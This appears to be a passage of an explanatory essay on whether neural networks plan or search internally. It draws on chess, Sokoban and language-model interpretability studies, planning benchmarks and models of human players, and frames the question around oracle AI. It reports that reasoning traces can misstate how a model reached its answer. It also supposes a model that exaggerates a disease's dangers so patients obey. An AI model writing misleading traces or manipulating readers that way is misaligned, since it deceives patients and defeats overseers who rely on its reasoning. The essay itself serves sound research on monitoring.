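Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts link each square to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach from it. When they cut the links leading out of the third move's destination, so that the network could not use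 information about what the piece would do there, the effect was at least that large in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

This is strong evidence that the network uses information about its own later moves. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also selected positions in which look-ahead was likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The network had also learned by imitating the results of an earlier network's look-ahead search.

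### Later work on the chess network

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves inside a chess network, though the seventh was hard to read. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal winning lines, disrupting the activity for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares the two lines. But different parts of the network mattered for different patterns of moves, and Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

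Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network processes competing moves along largely separate, parallel paths. This looks more like scoring several moves at once than following a tree of replies. In one position, the network assigned 28.8% to a queen move that gave immediate checkmate but 35.8% to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to activity that gave too much weight to a defensive consideration involving another pawn.

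A network can also find the right move internally and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Jenner and colleagues' network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the network's final answer was different. The network still seemed to be looking ahead in these puzzles, as a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

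The last layers had shifted towards safer moves, but most of the solutions were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The search that generates Leela's training targets would have put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective does not explain the failures. They suggest that the network applied habits that work in ordinary games to positions where they don't. Developers who judge an oracle only by its answers could therefore underestimate what it can work out.

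### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner may be stuck there permanently. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the STRIPS planning problems that Bylander studied.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network design that plays Sokoban very well. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its activity from one move to the next. It learns only from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. It has no built-in model of the game and, unlike Leela's network, no search program to imitate. This makes it a better test of whether rewarding good moves can produce planning.

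In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues call the network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the next box to leave it would go. Probes that read the network's activity did far better than probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

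The routes changed as the network kept computing. In one level, the arrows first showed a direct route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, though this is an interpretation the researchers drew from watching the arrows change.

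They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to make it favor the long one. Half the levels had routes for the player and half had routes for a box. For player routes, the edits worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for edits based on random probes. For box routes, they worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random probes.

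In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a network of the same design on hard standard levels. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction as intended 49% of the time. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

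### Extra time to compute

When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network stand still for the first six steps of a level, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Waiting more than 16 steps made it slightly worse. While the network waited, the plans they could read from its activity became longer and more accurate. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it had failed without that time because it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan covered the other boxes.

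The network also took extra time without being forced to wait. It sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The six forced steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The researchers then trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training on rewards had evidently made the network use extra steps for computation when its plan was not ready.

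### Reading the method from the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They looked for a score attached to each plan and found none. The amount of waiting a level needed also didn't match the number of positions A* had to examine to solve it.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers worked out the method from the weights themselves. The network's memory consists of 96 maps of the board, and 59 of them store routes. A high number on a square of a "push right" map means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

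1. Short pieces of route appear next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Each piece grows with every pass, going straight on where it can and turning where it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers on the maps. These spread back along a blocked piece and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. Where two routes for the same box conflict, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one wins.
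5. The network makes the move that the surviving plan gives for the player's square.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 route maps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections responsible for step 4 left both routes active. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the weights responsible for step 2 by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level. Four other separately trained networks had the same main features.

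Whether this is search depends mainly on step 4. The strength of a route's activity partly serves as a predicted outcome, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But it doesn't measure the route's length, even though the network loses reward for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

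On this evidence, the network does search. It generates several routes, discards those that would fail and chooses among the rest, though by a rougher standard than the reward it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a "mesa-optimizer", an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. The label fits, but the network's goal is to put boxes on targets, and the difference between its learned standard and the training reward is harmless.

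In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' findings. The teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They were better at reading plans from the network's activity than at changing those plans, and they did not find that the network plans from both ends. This is a weak independent check, because Chung was also an author of the original study and the study may have been in the models' training data.

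### Between a lookup and a search

By the definitions used so far, the Sokoban network is both an amortized policy and an explicit search. No outside program lists its options, but it generates and selects plans after it sees the level. This intermediate case can be called internal search, in which a network's ordinary computation generates candidate plans for the current situation and selects among them, using a method learned in training rather than stored choices.

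Internal search also has limits that a separate search program would not have. The Sokoban network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, however long it ran before moving. Leela's network has 15 layers and can't repeat them, which may be why its representation of the seventh move is so faint. Whether Leela's network searches is also less clear, because it plainly uses later moves but there is less evidence that it compares lines of play.

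Internal search leaves no list of candidates to inspect, so an operator can't rule it out by checking that an oracle has no search program attached. An oracle may search internally even when it answers in a single pass.

### What follows for premise 2

Yudkowsky defended premise 2 as a claim about what training is likely to produce, and the Sokoban network is a good example of what he meant. Its designers rewarded good moves, and it learned to select plans by something close to their predicted consequences.

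The conditions were favorable, however, because the rules are exact, the whole board is visible, and the network suits the grid by applying the same calculation to every square. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

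A network trained on the results of search doesn't always learn to search itself. In *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), researchers built a tactical preference into the search that trained a game-playing network, then removed it to see what the network had kept. Between two-thirds and six-sevenths of the resulting behavior still depended on search, and the network's advantage nearly vanished on board shapes it had not seen.

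A Sokoban level is in effect a prescriptive question, "How do I get these boxes onto these targets?", and the network can answer it for new layouts. But like the chess networks, it has learned only one kind of goal. Its training would not help it answer "How do I trap every box in a corner?", although the rules are the same.

Premise 2 is therefore true of some trained networks, including one whose designers gave it neither a planner nor examples of planning. It may be true of the same network on some inputs and not on others. Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and Leela's network may well rely on such rules when solving them. An oracle might likewise search when asked about a rare combination of illnesses, and do something closer to a lookup when asked about strep throat.

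## Whether language models plan when they give advice

People pursue many different goals with language models, which are networks that learn to continue text, whereas the Sokoban network has only one goal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next one.

Suppose a patient asks a language model how to get rid of a disease, and it replies with a six-step treatment plan. The model may have computed something about step six before it wrote step one, which is look-ahead within a forward pass. It may have proposed several treatments and rejected all but one in a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models now write before their final answer. Or it may have recalled a plan that appears on hundreds of medical websites, in which case doctors chose the treatment years ago. People call all of these planning,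 and each could produce the same six steps, word for word.

A model searches at the time of the question if it compares treatments in its reasoning trace, but not if it only recalls an answer. Look-ahead may or may not involve this kind of search, since a model can work toward a target without having compared it with others.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that language models look ahead comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written this line without looking ahead, by choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

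To find out, they built a second network that imitates most of the model's computation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound. They used it to trace which features contributed to each word the model wrote, then checked the result by turning the same features up or down in the real model.

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written anything in the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Suppressing both words and adding "green" affected the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" earlier in the line, so the model was leading up to its rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end on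 the inserted word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model represents two candidates at once and that one of them influences the words that come before it. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. They say the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A rhyme is also much easier to predict than a cure, because the model produces the whole rhyme itself.

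### Which models look ahead

A language model can contain information about later words without having looked ahead. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguished two explanations for such information. In "pre-caching", a model computes something it doesn't need for the next word because a later word will need it. With "breadcrumbs", what helps with the next word happens to help with later ones too. They trained some models so that errors on later words could not adjust earlier computation, which removes the incentive to pre-cache. The results suggested that models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, do little pre-caching, and that larger models do more.

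*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) presents evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Features that looked more pre-cached contributed less to predicting words up to five positions ahead.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict features of a model's answer from its internal activity before it wrote the answer. The probes were more accurate on larger models of the same family. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling this planning, because a probe could also predict the later output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They say a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and an earlier passage that fits it.

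Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant". Models with up to 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it less accurate.

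Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models toward a different rhyme, the models reached it about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for rhymes they chose themselves. But the rest of the line did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models had a target sound but did not use the rest of the line to prepare for it.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. The same model did look ahead on some programming problems. In one, it had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which has a formula containing (n+2). A feature for that "2" was active before the model began the formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this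 feature, the model began a different program instead, which gave wrong answers.

Size doesn't explain all of this. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights hold information about the rhyme at the line break but don't use it there. Instead, they go back to the last word of the first line. Yet in *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues could change many models' rhymes and answers to questions by adjusting the models' activity. The task also matters. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models completing strings from an artificial grammar computed mainly for the next few tokens, while models finding paths through a network computed much further ahead.

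Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to look ahead piecemeal, starting with common tasks where it improves their predictions most, rather than developing one general planning ability. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage looking further ahead, because it shows the model the correct next word even after a bad guess. Training by reward, which developers now use heavily, may encourage it more because the model has to continue from its own earlier words.

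### Search written out as text

Like Leela's chess network, a language model can do only so much in one pass. But it can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it on the next pass. Suppose the woman with the painful knee wants to be free of pain in two years but won't accept more than a 1% risk of a serious complication. A model's reasoning trace might go like this:

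1. Propose surgery, which has the best chance of success, at 75%.
2. Check it against her limit, and find that the risk is 2%.
3. Drop surgery and propose the injection, which is safe enough but has only a 20% chance.
4. Propose the exercise program, which has a 55% chance and no serious risk.
5. Compare the two remaining options and recommend exercise.

When a language model writes out possible actions, predicts their outcomes and chooses among them on that basis, it is running Karnofsky's loop with the text as its memory. No separate program runs the loop, so the model may skip an option, misjudge an outcome or stop too soon. When the loop works, though, it is explicit search.

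OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model that its developer had specifically trained to reason this way. The change shows in PlanBench, a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University first published in 2022. Its best-known problems involve rearranging three to five blocks in 2 to 16 steps. A disguised version uses the same problems but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but it removes the cues for a model that depends on remembered text about stacking blocks.

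*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that BLOOM, an early open model, solved 4 of 250 ordinary block-stacking problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best of the older models solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and that none solved as many as 5% of the disguised ones, in which the names were changed. The o1-preview model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when the names were random strings. It solved only 24% of a set of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

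Those scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later added results for newer models. Google's Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of the disguised block problems without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33%, but that score is hard to interpret because the model may have been set to do little reasoning before answering. Another model graded the plans, and its grades for the same set of answers varied by up to 12 percentage points.

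La Malfa and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal language and pass it to a conventional planner, which solved all the disguised block problems. The planner does the searching in this setup, though a user who saw only the final plan couldn't tell.

The strongest evidence that models themselves can plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they also updated for newer models. They created 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and let the models use no tools. A program checked every plan. These are the numbers of problems solved:

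| | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planner had half an hour per problem on modest hardware and used far less energy than the models. Still, a list of memorized plans would not have covered these problems.

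A model could still remember the type of problem. Gemini's traces showed that it often recognized Sokoban even when every name was a random string. It consistently recognized four of the eight kinds of problem and never the other four. But when the names were disguised, it solved seven fewer problems among the kinds it recognized and seven fewer among the kinds it didn't, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

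Familiar words matter more for weaker set-ups. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the conditions in block problems while keeping the shortest solutions the same. The success rate of their model, which could write at most 2,048 tokens, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually wrote far more tokens on the disguised problems than on the ordinary ones, sometimes more than 60,000. Long reasoning may make up for the missing familiar words.

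### How much of this is search

A model can also produce a long trace by carrying out a known method. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro block problems with up to hundreds of towers. The model found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to collect, where conventional planners had failed. When it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan.

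Bohnet and colleagues take this steady rate as evidence that the model simulates the moves one after another and in effect runs a search algorithm in its trace. The evidence for simulation is convincing, but comparing many alternative plans should take more text per step as the problems grow. A constant rate looks more like the result of applying one good method, such as clearing the blocks above the one you need and then moving it. Such a method was easy to apply to these problems because no tower held more than one block that the model had to collect.

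When the researchers put two such blocks in each tower, the model solved about the same share of problems as before, 58%, but the share it solved in the fewest possible steps fell from 21% to 10%. Its working plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues saw something similar in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often used Bylander's simple method of putting every block on the table first.

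The model recalls the method and applies it to the case at hand, as a doctor does when following a treatment protocol. The resulting steps are new, so the model does more than recall a plan, but it searches far less than Korf's Rubik's Cube program did.

Models may be weaker when they have to consider every possible plan. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview correctly identified only 27% of impossible block problems, and for more than half it produced a complete plan that could not work. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion weights. Larger models and longer traces improved results on checking whether an action was possible and what it would change, but barely helped with working out which situations could ever be reached. Seven of the eight models for which the set-up worked did no better when they could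 keep files of unexplored options and dead ends.

This bears directly on questions like "Does any plan exist?" But frontier models are much larger than the ones Huang and colleagues tested, and limits of this kind have not lasted. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models got worse on simple Sokoban puzzles once the solution took more than 25 moves. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini-3-flash solved 76% of puzzles from the same set with corridors 90 to 100 squares long.

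### Whether the trace shows how the answer arose

If a model searches through options in text, an operator could read that text to see which options the model considered and why it rejected some of them. This works only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to explain addition the way people do separately from learning to add. Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents what a model does internally, and that doctors may therefore be unable to rely on it.

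In that example the model explained itself after answering, but reasoning written before the answer can mislead too. A reader's comment on Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a mathematical example in which Claude settled on the final number and then wrote steps that led to it. The reader noted that Claude does the same when it rhymes, choosing a word such as "rabbit" and then writing a line that leads to it. A model might likewise settle on surgery and then write a comparison that favors it.

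A trace can also omit something the model has worked out. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to tell from a model's activity whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. On average, the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' stated judgments.

Traces are probably more trustworthy on hard problems. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so it did not need its explanation to get the answer. There is no evidence that any model can produce a 200-step plan for an unfamiliar blocks problem in a single pass. GPT-4.1, which does not write a long trace by default, solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' disguised problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's failures tended to be on the problems where its traces were longest. When an answer depends on that much text, the model must be doing some of the computation there. Outsiders may still not see this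 computation; Bohnet and colleagues, for example, could read only Google's summaries of the traces.

### From puzzles to advice

Puzzles specify the available actions, their effects and the goal, while people who ask for advice usually state only the goal, and often only part of it. Of these tests, the closest to advice is Natural Plan, a set of scheduling problems from Google. In one type, a traveler wants to visit several cities for a set number of days each, using only direct flights. Gemini-3-flash solved 98% of a sample of these, but GPT-5.4 solved 5%.

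La Malfa and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the test counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city the traveler was leaving. If GPT-5.4 did the same, it was giving sensible advice for a slightly different request, though a human travel agent would have asked the traveler how to count the day.

Most requests for advice also require the model to supply the facts about which actions lead to which outcomes. To answer "How do I get rid of this disease?", it has to recall treatments and how well they work, and it may then compare them or repeat the most common recommendation. For strep throat, both methods give penicillin. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers could trace a model's activity back from a broad act, such as making a particular suggestion, much as they do from a single word, but that little earlier work had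 done this.

Current frontier models can plan when someone gives them the actions and the goal, even if the problem is new and the names in it are meaningless. Until mid-2024, it was fair to say that most models couldn't plan. Developers have released stronger models than Gemini 3.1 Pro since these results, including GPT-6 Astra, so the results probably understate what models can do. The studies of look-ahead within a pass are less up to date, since they mostly cover small open models. A 2-billion-weight model that improvises its rhymes is weak evidence about the largest models, which probably look further ahead.

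A frontier model clearly can plan, but none of this establishes that it does so when it recommends a treatment. People often repeat what they have heard even when they could work out the answer themselves. Recall would be enough for a common illness, but it is much less likely to produce good advice for a patient with three conditions whose treatments interfere with one another. A model that reliably gave good advice in such cases would probably be comparing options.

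### An experiment on advice

The tests above vary the puzzle or the names in it. A direct test of advice would change one detail of a request at a time and check whether the recommendation changes when it should.

The woman with the painful knee would make a good test case, because each version of her question has a correct answer. The researchers could tell a model the prospects for each of the three treatments but give the treatments made-up names, so that it couldn't rely on medical knowledge. They could then change how soon she wants relief, how much risk she accepts, or the prospects themselves. For example, if she is thinking two years ahead and won't accept more than a 1% risk, the model should recommend exercise, but it should switch to surgery if the researchers lower the risk of surgery to 0.5%.

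Researchers could also test whether the model weighs outcomes or only follows rules like "avoid risk". If it weighs outcomes, its recommendation should switch from surgery to exercise as the patient describes a serious complication as increasingly bad, at the point where the two treatments' average scores are equal. Reordering or renaming the treatments should not change the recommendation.

The same test with real treatments would show how strongly a model relies on recall. If the request describes a strain of strep throat that penicillin no longer cures and includes trial results for two other drugs, a model that still recommends penicillin is repeating what it has read. Running each version with and without a reasoning trace would show whether the model needs to write out the comparison. In open models, researchers could also alter the activity that represents a predicted outcome, as they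 did with chess moves, and see whether the recommendation changes.

The researchers could also test whether the model foresees what happens when someone takes its advice. In a separate conversation, they could describe the patient and ask the descriptive question "What happens if she has the surgery?" If the model predicts a poor result for the treatment it recommended, its advice didn't come from its own predictions.

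In the earlier example of the diet and the pill, the diet cures more of the patients who follow it, but few do. If a request asks only for the most effective treatment, the answer should be the diet. If the model recommends the pill instead once it learns that only 20% of patients keep to the diet, it is taking into account how people will respond to its advice, as a sensible doctor might. If it also starts exaggerating the dangers of the disease so that more patients obey, it is choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

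## Predicting what happens when other people are planning too

Many descriptive questions, unlike "What happens if I have knee surgery?", are about people who make plans. If a baker asks what will happen if she cuts her prices, the answer depends on how the baker across the street responds, and he will choose his response based on the results he expects. To predict his response, an oracle may first have to work out what he should do.

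### Seven stones

Two players share a pile of seven stones. They take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The player who moves first asks an oracle, "What happens if I take two?"

This question is descriptive because she has named the action. Taking two leaves five stones. A perfect opponent then takes one and leaves four. Whether she takes one, two or three of those, he can take the rest, so she loses. To predict this, the oracle has to answer "What should a player do with five stones?", which is a prescriptive question with his goal in place of hers.

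Her prospects depend on how well he plans:

| Opponent | Her chance of winning after taking two |
|---|---|
| Always moves at random | 8 in 9 |
| Takes all the stones when he can, otherwise moves at random | 2 in 3 |
| Plays perfectly | None |

The random opponent leaves her two or three stones two times in three, and she wins by taking them all. Otherwise he leaves four, and her best move is to take one. She then wins unless he takes the last three.

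The forecast also depends on her own later moves, which the question doesn't mention. The figures in the table are based on her playing as well as she can after taking two, so the oracle has to plan her moves too.

In this game, "What should I take?" is the easier question. Taking three leaves four stones and wins against all of these opponents, so the oracle can answer without knowing anything about the one the user faces. An operator who allowed only descriptive questions would rule out this question and allow the harder one.

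An oracle can make a rough forecast without most of this work. A beginner at chess can predict from the ratings that a grandmaster will beat her, even if she can't predict any of the moves. An oracle with records of thousands of stone games could similarly learn that good players usually win when someone leaves them five stones. Forecasting a planner requires planning only when the answer depends on details that the oracle can't predict from such patterns.

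### How far ahead people think

In a game that economists use to study this, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way guesses 22, and someone who expects them to guess 22 guesses 15. If everyone continues this reasoning without limit, and expects everyone else to do so, they all pick 0.

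Real players stop reasoning well before they reach 0. In experiments the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first-time players picked about 37 on average, and many guessed close to 33 or 22. In 2005 more than 19,000 readers of the Danish newspaper *Politiken* played, and the average was about 32, so the winning number was just under 22. A reader who picked 0, the right choice if every player reasons perfectly, would have lost.

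To forecast this game, an oracle has to estimate how far people actually reason. It will guess too high if it assumes they choose at random and too low if it assumes they reason perfectly. Groups that play repeatedly pick lower numbers each time, so the depth of reasoning it should assume also changes.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess players plan, and websites have recorded hundreds of millions of their games, so researchers can test whether a program has to search to predict their moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) took positions from Lichess games and checked how often different programs chose the move the person had played.

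They first tried Stockfish, limiting how many moves ahead it could look. The strongest versions predicted players best at almost every level, but matched at most 41% of moves. The best version of Leela matched 46%. If weak players were simply strong players who looked less far ahead, the more limited versions of Stockfish should have predicted them best. Levels of reasoning work well in the guessing game, but people's limits in chess are evidently more complicated than a shorter search.

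McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained Maia, a network like Leela's, on human games to predict the moves people make instead of the moves that win. They built nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each version was most accurate for players at or near its own level, and the best matched 53% of moves. When they added a small search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

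Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the result depends on the kind of search. Theirs looked for moves that scored well on

expected result − λ × (distance from the human model's predictions).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is large, the program stays close to what Maia thinks a person would do. If λ is small, it plays whatever the search likes best. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each setting predicted, with 50 simulated continuations per move:

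| Players | No search | Search held close to the human model | Search held most loosely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains from search are small, but they grow with the strength of the chess players, as one would expect if stronger players plan more. Search helped each Maia version even more when it predicted players stronger than those it had trained on. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the model with search also won more than 85% of games against the same model without it.

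Better networks have since improved accuracy more than search did. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network for all ratings, whose largest gains over the original Maia were in predicting errors and blunders. On a common test of 884,049 positions, the original matched 51.6% of players' moves and Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Monroe and colleagues built a third version of Maia using the design of their chess-playing network, and it matched 57.1% without search. Allie, a rival program more than four times the size of that version, matched 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it.

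Search improves predictions more for the very best players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, used Maia-3 to find the 16 likeliest moves in a position and Stockfish to score them, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the scores. He trained a second copy on the same games without the scores. The scores reduced the prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The improvement was largest, at 41%, in positions where the move Maia-3 rated likeliest was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it.

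For players rated 2500 to 2800, Carlson's system barely improved on Maia-3. This is weak evidence that search doesn't help at that level, because Stockfish had scored only the slower games in that range, a few percent of the total. In his cleaner test, on Go, search did not improve predictions of strong amateurs, but it reduced the error for professionals by about 2%, both in games from 2025 and in games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman programs.

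Most of these games were fast, so people had little time to calculate. Jacob and colleagues found signs that search helps more in slower games. An oracle can probably predict most people's quick decisions from past examples, but it may need to search to predict experts who have had time to think.

### What a network holds back when it predicts a beginner

A network that correctly predicts a beginner's blunder might have missed the better move, or it might have the information needed to find that move and still predict the blunder. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked inside Maia-2 to find out which. Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input, so they could change the rating without changing the position or the weights. They gathered more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one.

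Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's activity. The probes were about 96% accurate, whatever rating the network was given. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns this activity into a move. For players rated below 1200, the share of positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

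Some of that rise may come from the retraining, since the researchers trained a separate last layer for each concept, and each one worked much less well on positions involving other concepts. But a gentler intervention also raised the figure. Amplifying the activity associated with the relevant concept raised it to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

The rating can also change how a network uses its layers. Maia-3 represents a rating as a point on a line between a "weak" setting and a "strong" one. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that moving toward the strong end makes the network use deeper layers, although its weights stay the same.

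An oracle that answers "What would a beginner do?" may therefore hold much of what it needs to answer "What should I do?"

### Planning on behalf of rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at the same moment, so each has to predict what the others will do. Cicero, a program that Meta entered in an online league in 2022, makes these predictions by planning for the other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe roughly this procedure:

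1. A network trained on human games estimates what each player is likely to do, given the board and the messages so far.
2. A planning program adjusts the estimates. It assumes that each player wants a good result but departs from usual human play only at a cost, as in Jacob and colleagues' formula.
3. Cicero picks the action that does best against the predicted moves, with a small penalty for straying from what its own messages suggest.
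4. A language model writes messages that fit the plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not rely on the first step alone because a network that only imitates can learn false connections between what people write and how they move. In one test, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that the English fleet would withdraw, and it withdrew its own. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and kept its defenses in place. In a third version, England agreed on condition that France leave two territories. Cicero pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place, because England's plan would have left it too exposed.

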